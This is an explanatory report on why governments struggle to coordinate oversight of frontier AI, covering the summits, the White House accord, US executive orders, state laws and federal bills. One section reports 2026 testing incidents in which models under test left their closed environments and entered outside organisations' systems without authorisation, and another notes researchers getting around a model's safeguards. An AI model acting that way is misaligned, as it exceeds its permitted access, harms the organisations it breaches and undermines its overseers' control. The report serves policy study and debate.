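# Why governments struggle to coordinate oversight of frontier AI

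## What frontier AI oversight consists of and what coordination would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems that people build on them. Examples are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the "agents" that use such models to carry out long tasks, like writing and running software, with little human help. A few companies, known as developers, train these models. Oversight means everything that governments, independent experts and the developers themselves do to find out what the models are capable of, decide what is acceptable, and act when something goes wrong. Many countries have some oversight, but their efforts rarely fit together. A government considering going further alone must deal with the fear that investment will move to a country with lighter rules.

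The usual definition of frontier AI comes from the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union adopted in November 2023. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The boundary therefore moves as models improve, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary by 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, also defines the term by capability and sets no minimum for model size or training compute. Such a definition does not go out of date, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to decide which models it covers, and a law cannot leave that undecided.

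Some of the harms are already common. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count fraud, cyberattacks, false information and failures in critical services among them. They cite message campaigns, recorded by the FBI since April 2025, in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials. They treat catastrophic outcomes, such as people losing control of highly autonomous systems, separately. These could do far more damage, but researchers do not yet understand well what would cause them.

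These risks cross borders because people almost anywhere in the world can use a model over the internet, or download it if the developer has released it openly, and use it to attack targets in any country. A government can regulate every developer on its own soil and still leave its citizens exposed to a model from abroad. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, concludes that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate. Countries with no developers of their own are in an even weaker position. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that they increasingly use systems whose standards they have little say in.

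### Three layers of oversight

In scientific assessments, experts summarise the evidence on AI capabilities and risks for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support one, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, according to the summit chair's statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023). It became the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel. An assessment can change what officials know and worry about, but it does not oblige anyone to act.

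Voluntary commitments are public pledges that carry no legal penalty of their own if the company or government breaks them. The best-known set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In May 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies had signed them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the dangers of its models, which risks it would consider intolerable, and how it will avoid them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international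 assessment, welcomed the commitments when they were announced, but added that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Binding law is the layer of oversight that carries penalties. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by level of risk and sets different duties for each. Several American states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI. Developers cannot abandon a law as they can a pledge, but a law binds them only within the jurisdiction of the government that passed it.

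In practice, the line between voluntary commitments and law is blurred. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a planned release (*Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*, The Straits Times, 2026). That same year, his administration invoked national security to hold back new OpenAI and Anthropic models until it was satisfied with the companies' assurances. Companies may therefore not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary test.

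### Four tasks of coordination

Governance is coordinated when governments and companies use compatible standards, share evidence and warnings, and agree in advance who acts when a risk appears, even if their laws differ. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Other governments would have to believe the finding. They would need to have already agreed that such an ability calls for certain safeguards, and they would need some way to make the developer apply them. If the model caused damage anyway, they would have to know who warns whom. Coordination therefore involves four tasks, which are agreeing on the evidence, setting common standards, enforcing them, and responding to incidents.

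To agree on the evidence, governments need tests whose results others can compare and check. The Atlantic Council argues that governments, companies and research bodies each develop their own methods, so two reports on the same danger may not measure the same thing. This problem is partly technical, and rivals can work on it without trusting each other much.

Standards are more political, because they set how much danger is acceptable. The usual tool is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model triggers a safeguard or response that the parties have already agreed. In May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight or help non-state groups towards chemical or biological weapons. They had not yet decided where to set those thresholds, and Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines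 on AI risk* noted that their statement "lacked specificity".

Enforcement requires verification, which means checking that a developer or state is doing what it agreed to without relying on its word, and consequences for a breach. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI as of August 2026. Most did fairly well on having institutions and offices in place but were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's five priorities for joint action include checking whether commitments are kept but no penalties for breaking them, which is probably as far as a report with contributors from so many countries and companies could go.

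Incident response includes both the warning and the action that follows. The Atlantic Council says that AI incidents are reported inconsistently, if at all, and that there is no shared vocabulary for recording what failed. Fewer than 30% of the countries in the 24-country study had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study counted only arrangements that outsiders could verify from public information, so it would underrate a country whose security services share warnings privately. However, such private channels are little help to countries outside them.

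### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Most of the joint texts on these tasks come from a series of international summits, each with a different host and a largely different agenda.

- Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023: the participating governments, including the United States and China, agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "respective" national policies in response.
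- Seoul, South Korea, May 2024: alongside the company pledges and the ministers' promise of shared thresholds, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (some countries now call them security institutes).
- Paris, France, February 2025: about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which ranged over access, jobs, energy use and market concentration as well as safety.
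- New Delhi, India, February 2026: 92 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, and a group of companies made two further voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).
- Geneva, Switzerland, 21–22 June 2027 (planned): the Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", as the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out.

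In the Bletchley text, governments agreed to study the risks together but make their own rules, "recognising our approaches may differ", and that division has lasted. Seoul was the one meeting where they tried to go further. The UK government announced at the time that the network of institutes would share information about models and monitor safety incidents. The thresholds would have been a common standard. Nine months later, the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and "noted" the voluntary commitments, but set no thresholds.

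In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection of essays on the New Delhi summit, Singh traces a shift in focus from existential risk at Bletchley to "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes" in New Delhi. The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention frontier AI. In its passage on security, governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary, non-binding shared library of technical tools. These priorities may well be right for a government whose citizens lack affordable computing power, but they left the unfinished work from Seoul without an obvious forum.

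The signatories changed from summit to summit. The United States and China both backed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but China is missing from the ministers' statement at Seoul and from the leaders' text in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. BBC News's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance told delegates too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", while the British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers from the American endorsement at New Delhi a year later that Washington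 may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global structures. That seems a fair reading, although the United States had refused the Paris statement even though it created no formal enforcement structure.

Governments also meet separately through the United Nations. All UN members held their first joint meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the EU's representative noted in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

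### The testing incidents of 2026

Later that July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August.

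The three cases are not equally alarming. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that OpenAI's agent found its own way to the internet, while at Anthropic and Meta a configuration error had left the connection open. Both companies had hired the same outside evaluator, Irregular, which told Reuters that the fault was the same both times. A single contractor's mistake thus affected two competing developers, and one purpose of shared incident reporting is to catch such repeats early.

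The differences hardly mattered politically. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced development. On 3 September, the New York State Assembly's *Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the legislators behind three American state laws, called the incidents a "warning shot". On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the EU began the President of the Republic of Finland's *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) by referring to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no company, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* linked the passage to all three and noted that neither the United States nor China had signed.

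### Five positions

People alarmed by the same events still disagree about who should oversee frontier AI. Supporters of voluntary commitments want developers to make and publish their own pledges under few legal rules, because they expect the innovation lost to heavy regulation to outweigh the gain in safety. Supporters of binding domestic law want duties enforced by penalties, and want each country or region to legislate without waiting for the others. A third camp would create one international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a threshold. The September signatories have shown interest in this but have not yet firmly committed to it. The Atlantic Council would instead connect existing institutes in a network with no central authority, arguing that technical cooperation can start now and political agreement will be slow. Governments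 that put development first are most concerned with whether their people will get affordable access to AI at all, and on whose terms.

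## The case for voluntary commitments and few rules

The most powerful supporter of voluntary commitments is the Trump administration. Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that made frontier developers share safety test results with the federal government. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, an essay for the free-market James Madison Institute, that the reasoning was that the requirement would slow innovation and make the country lose its lead over China. An order in December 2025 made it national policy to pursue "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" framework, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). Free-market think tanks and parts of the industry share this outlook, though they don't agree with everything the administration has done since.

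### Why supporters want few rules

Models change faster than legislation. Officials who write a rule today have to guess what models will be able to do when it takes effect, and if they guess wrong, the rule either misses a new danger or forbids something harmless. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that rules imposed before any harm has occurred risk being too prescriptive, while voluntary commitments leave companies and officials room to adapt. This is a good argument against writing a particular test or amount of computing power into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to hire an auditor, which should still make sense after models have changed a lot.

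Developers also know their own systems best. They see a model before anyone else does and can examine it in ways that an outside official cannot. They have a commercial reason to be careful too. "Safety is how trust is earned", said Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The July break-in at Hugging Face complicates the argument that developers know best. Hugging Face contained the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected the break-in to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI knew more about its models than any regulator could have, but still did not know what they were doing. A supporter of voluntary commitments could answer that companies need better internal monitoring, which OpenAI and others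 have since promised.

This camp worries about licensing because large companies can afford to comply and small ones may not. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and consumer protection in the United States. He has warned that companies can use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubts the sincerity of developers that ask for regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. The developers want the exemptions so that they can agree among themselves to limit development. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less. But without some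 exemption, companies that voluntarily agreed to slow down together would be taking a legal risk.

Supporters also expect that if a government delays its own developers, customers and investors will go to foreign developers that face no delay. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a geopolitical forecasting firm, warned in June that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. How much investment moves in response to regulation is a separate, empirical question.

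Even if the fear of losing the race is justified, it is only an argument against acting alone. Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The employees who petitioned Washington in July, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started from much the same premise but asked for international action. The race supports a policy of few rules only if rivals will not join such an effort.

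### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of about one page subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the fullest expression of the case for self-regulation. (Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The accord began within the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, and then circulated a draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

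The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
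- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This body independently assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The clause on unintended hacking responds directly to the summer's testing incidents. The layers are meant to catch one another's failures, so if a team misses a fault or plays it down, an auditor and a board committee could still catch it. The design is sensible if the auditor is competent and the directors are willing to overrule management.

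The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed alongside Trump. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the data company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No foreign developer signed either. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest technology companies in the world, have therefore not promised to maintain the four layers. A company that did not sign may still accept scrutiny. In May, Microsoft had joined Google and xAI in agreeing to share early models with the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

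The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". In it, the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and say they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them.

The accord's supporters interpret that clause differently. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei said the accord was only "a start", as Basu reports. Sacks thinks the accord makes further rules less necessary, but Amodei presumably sees it as a step towards them.

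Because of the clause, the worry about incumbents also applies to the accord, since a voluntary text that the biggest companies draft can protect them about as well as a licence can. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary critical of the large developers, argues that all six signatories already run safety teams, commission outside evaluations and have board oversight. If Congress copied the accord into law, they would comply on the first day, and smaller competitors would have to pay to build the same structure. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord, has a similar concern that smaller companies had no part in writing what may become the industry's standard.

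### The December deadlines

The companies set no dates in September. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to the timetable below, taken from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The timetable lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI, which had signed earlier.

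| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene its independent board committee for a compliance review |

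These dates make the accord easier to check. In October there was no way to tell whether Meta was late, but on 1 January anyone can ask whether it has hired an auditor.

The timetable gives less detail about what the auditors will do. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which to finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it received nothing from them for a year. The commitment to a board review is weaker still. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold one. The "minimum internal standards" are internal to each company, so the six companies may each adopt a different minimum.

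The September accord also names no shared auditor or single testing method, and leaves standards to regular meetings among the companies, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. For a government trying to compare Google's models with OpenAI's, this matters more than the lack of penalties, because two auditors using different tests could both report that controls are "operating as intended" and mean different things. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board committee, so a foreign regulator would learn the results only if the company or Washington passed them on.

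According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter in mid-October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That gives it until mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies will have set their own minimum standards. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science and technology advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

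### How a promise could become enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may still face a penalty, because the FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. If a developer tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls when no such auditor exists, the FTC could treat the statement as deception and bring a case. The Cato Institute sees this as the accord's main strength, because companies can still choose their methods and auditors while the government gains a way to punish those that break their commitments. Cato adds that audits would help courts after an accident by showing whether a company had been reckless or had met a danger that nobody had foreseen.

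This fits the rest of the philosophy because the FTC would apply an old law after a promise was broken, and Congress would not have to predict anything. Ferguson likewise warns against new regulation but insists, as Baker Botts reports, that the government will strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct. His agency has opened an investigation into AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic over possible unfair or deceptive acts, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that such investigations can end in civil penalties.

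The theory is untested for this accord, and it works better for some promises than for others. Whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December is a question of fact, but a company could defend almost any set of controls as "robust". A promise to "aim" for a board meeting would be hard to break. Suing would also be politically delicate for the FTC. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration ordered a review of the agency's earlier investigations and settlements to remove anything that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The same administration would have to let the agency sue a company over a pledge that the president celebrated in person. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, does not expect self-regulation to work, and in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) she calls the industry's past attempts "a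 proven failure".

The Cato Institute points to a different gap in the accord, which sets out in some detail what companies must do but barely covers what the government may do. It doesn't specify which agency decides whether controls are robust, whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, or whether a breach would bring a fine or allow officials to keep the company's models off the market. Cato also asks what happens if a new developer never signs. A court might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care and hold the newcomer to it, but that would take years of litigation. Cato argues that leaving these questions open gives the executive wide latitude to punish a developer and little need to justify itself.

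This is a serious objection for a libertarian organisation, because unlimited discretion is worse for business than many written rules. There was also a real example of the problem in what had happened to Anthropic in June.

### The June order and the export controls

The administration had moved some way from its hands-off policy by then. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials drafted an order on testing such models before release, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* cites people familiar with the discussions who said that AI companies and Sacks had warned that a 90-day review would be too burdensome. Executives at several of the largest developers then told the White House that it could not put off an order forever,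 because their models kept getting more powerful.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It cut the period to 30 days, although some in the industry had wanted 14, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a system that works roughly like this:

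1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. They use it to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, in consultation with other officials.
3. If it is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

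This is a capability threshold of the kind governments at Seoul had hoped to develop together, but a single country sets it, covers only cyber abilities, and keeps the benchmark secret. There are fair reasons for secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability could guide attackers and would let developers train their models to pass.

Under the executive order, developers "may" take part at each step. The order expressly states that it does not create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Mondaq nonetheless expected participation to become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract the attention of national security officials.

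Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its two latest models, Mythos and Fable 5, were now subject to export restrictions. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, officials acted on evidence that Amazon researchers had found a narrow way around those safeguards and obtained information about weaknesses in websites. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

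The restriction covered foreign nationals wherever they were, in theory including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone's access to the models, which became available again on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organisations the federal government had vetted, Stratfor reports.

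Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats both cases as examples of the voluntary system in operation. That may be slightly oversimplified, because the framework was not due until August. In Anthropic's case, the administration relied on export controls, a separate power it already had. The order's disclaimer could therefore be accurate without protecting anyone, because it limits only what officials can do under the order, not what they can do under their other powers.

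### Licensing without published rules

The administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who is allowed to read it. In October the legal site Lawfare carried the fullest argument that this amounts to licensing. The argument is about practice more than legal form. A developer that submits its model before release, waits for officials, and knows that they have already forced one competitor to withdraw its models is in much the same position as a licence applicant, except that an ordinary applicant can read the criteria and usually appeal.

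Critics on both sides of American politics had reached a similar view. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as a de facto licensing regime that companies could not really refuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the model's release. It also suggested that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. That is speculation, but it is hard to disprove because the criteria are unpublished. By the end of June, some in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*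 (2026).

A supporter of self-regulation can fairly say that none of this discredits the idea, since the administration departed from it. Loesel had opposed federal vetting of models in May, before the order existed. But the departure suggests that the policy is hard to sustain. The administration most hostile to AI regulation intervened within weeks of a model alarming its security officials, and it had few published rules to act under. Other governments would probably feel the same pressure, so a country that writes no rules in advance may still end up with restrictions that officials improvise one company at a time.

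Other countries have a particular interest in one of Conner's questions, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, an AI security institute in London or Tokyo could lose early access to American models because of a document it is not allowed to read.

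## The case for binding national and regional law

Supporters of binding law want legislators to set rules in advance for what the Trump administration has been deciding one company at a time. A statute can specify which developers it covers, what they must do, and what officials may order when a model alarms them. It therefore limits the government as well as the companies, and a developer that disagrees with an order can cite the statute in court.

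The main argument for binding law is that it can apply to companies that do not volunteer, as long as they do business where it is in force. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House accord, no foreign developer signed it, and a developer founded next year will have promised nothing. A law also stays in force when a company's executives change. A new chief executive can withdraw a safety framework within a day, whereas repealing a law usually takes months and happens in public.

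Law also makes competing developers share the burden of caution. A developer that spends three months on outside testing loses customers if its competitor releases straight away. When a law requires the same tests of both, neither gains by skipping them. But a developer that sells mainly in other countries could still gain an advantage over them by skipping the tests.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other organisations in making this case to the US Senate. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent audits. They welcomed the companies' recent moves towards openness but noted that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control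 of unreleased models. This is probably their best point, because outsiders can't use these models and must rely on developers to tell them about such incidents.

### The laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models as well as its better-known rules for categories of use. The Act states developers' duties in fairly general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet them. A developer that signs and follows the Code can use it to show the regulator that it complies. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

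Although the Code is voluntary, a company that leaves it must still obey the law and find a less convenient way to prove that it does, whereas a company that leaves the White House accord is free of its commitments. The arrangement also partly answers the Cato Institute's worry about prescriptive rules, since experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend an act. But it makes the drafting of the Code more important, because a weak code would give developers an easy way to satisfy a strict law.

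In the United States, binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. Tam, in *United States*, a survey by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes laws in four of them:

- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- **New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.
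- **Illinois.** Developers must undergo annual independent audits of their compliance from 2028.
- **Connecticut.** A narrower law deals with internal channels for reporting risks and with protection for whistleblowers.

New York's law is not yet in force in December 2026. The Illinois law was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to a press release from Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, so no American statute will compel an audit before 2028. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to appoint auditors by the end of this month. The voluntary route is faster, but until 2028 a company could abandon its promise without breaking an audit law.

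The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York laws both distinguish "frontier developers" from "large frontier developers" and apply a revenue test only to the large ones. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little can therefore still be a frontier developer under the state laws. A federal draft published in June would have excluded it, because the draft required revenue of more than $50 million even for the basic category.

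The legislators who sponsored the Californian, New York and Illinois laws do not think their own work is enough. In their joint statement of 3 September, which called the summer's testing incidents a warning shot, they asked all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework together, third parties would be able to verify it, and it would hold back the race for capability until safety work had overtaken it. The sponsors described coordinated pacing as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, but they did not see it as a replacement for state, federal or international action, according to the New York State Assembly text.

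Legislators who have just passed strict laws rarely ask the companies for a voluntary agreement. These legislators did so because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The Illinois audit date illustrates this weakness in the case for law. But a voluntary agreement has its own difficulty under antitrust law.

California may soon go much further. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for giving the state power to issue emergency shutdown orders and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the states are the best hope for fast action, since Congress is slow and the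 White House is unpredictable.

### Who could block a model under the federal proposals

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but by early December it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the bill's terms.

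| Proposal | Who may block a model | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | The federal government, if it finds the model dangerous | Stronger state laws survive and weaker ones give way |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government, which must approve an advanced model before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary, who could also issue emergency orders to halt a model | Stronger state laws survive |
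| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Some state laws fall, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It concentrates on disclosure, risk management plans, incident reports and independent audits. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, but the Foundation for American Innovation noted that even the July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

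Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues observe that this licensing law would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The improvement for developers would be that Congress had set out the system publicly. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations to examine models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

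Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor so far. The bill would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Officials could also require a developer to limit the growth of its models' capabilities and maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations and describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

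The proposals differ most over what happens while nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. MONITOR would keep the model off the market until the government approves it, while Anthropic's bill would leave it on the market until the government convinces a judge. In the June case, the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might have been enough to delay a licence under MONITOR, but it probably would not have persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic has an interest in making models hard to block, but its experience in June also gives it good reason to want a judge involved.

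A power over releases would also have done little about the summer's testing incidents, since the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering such cases, because evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it would not have covered the breach, which met neither of the two conditions described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026): the system must be offered to third parties, and the incident must occur outside structured testing.

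The SAFE AI Act's main problem is timing. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply to developers until the middle of 2028.

### The dispute over overriding state law

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The federal rule can be a "ceiling", which bars states from requiring more, or a "floor", which lets them add stronger protections. The technology industry has spent two years trying to get a ceiling, or at least a pause in state legislation, and has mostly failed.

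In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Six months later, agencies had missed several of the order's deadlines. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, which the Federal Communications Commission needed before it could begin its own work on a federal disclosure standard.

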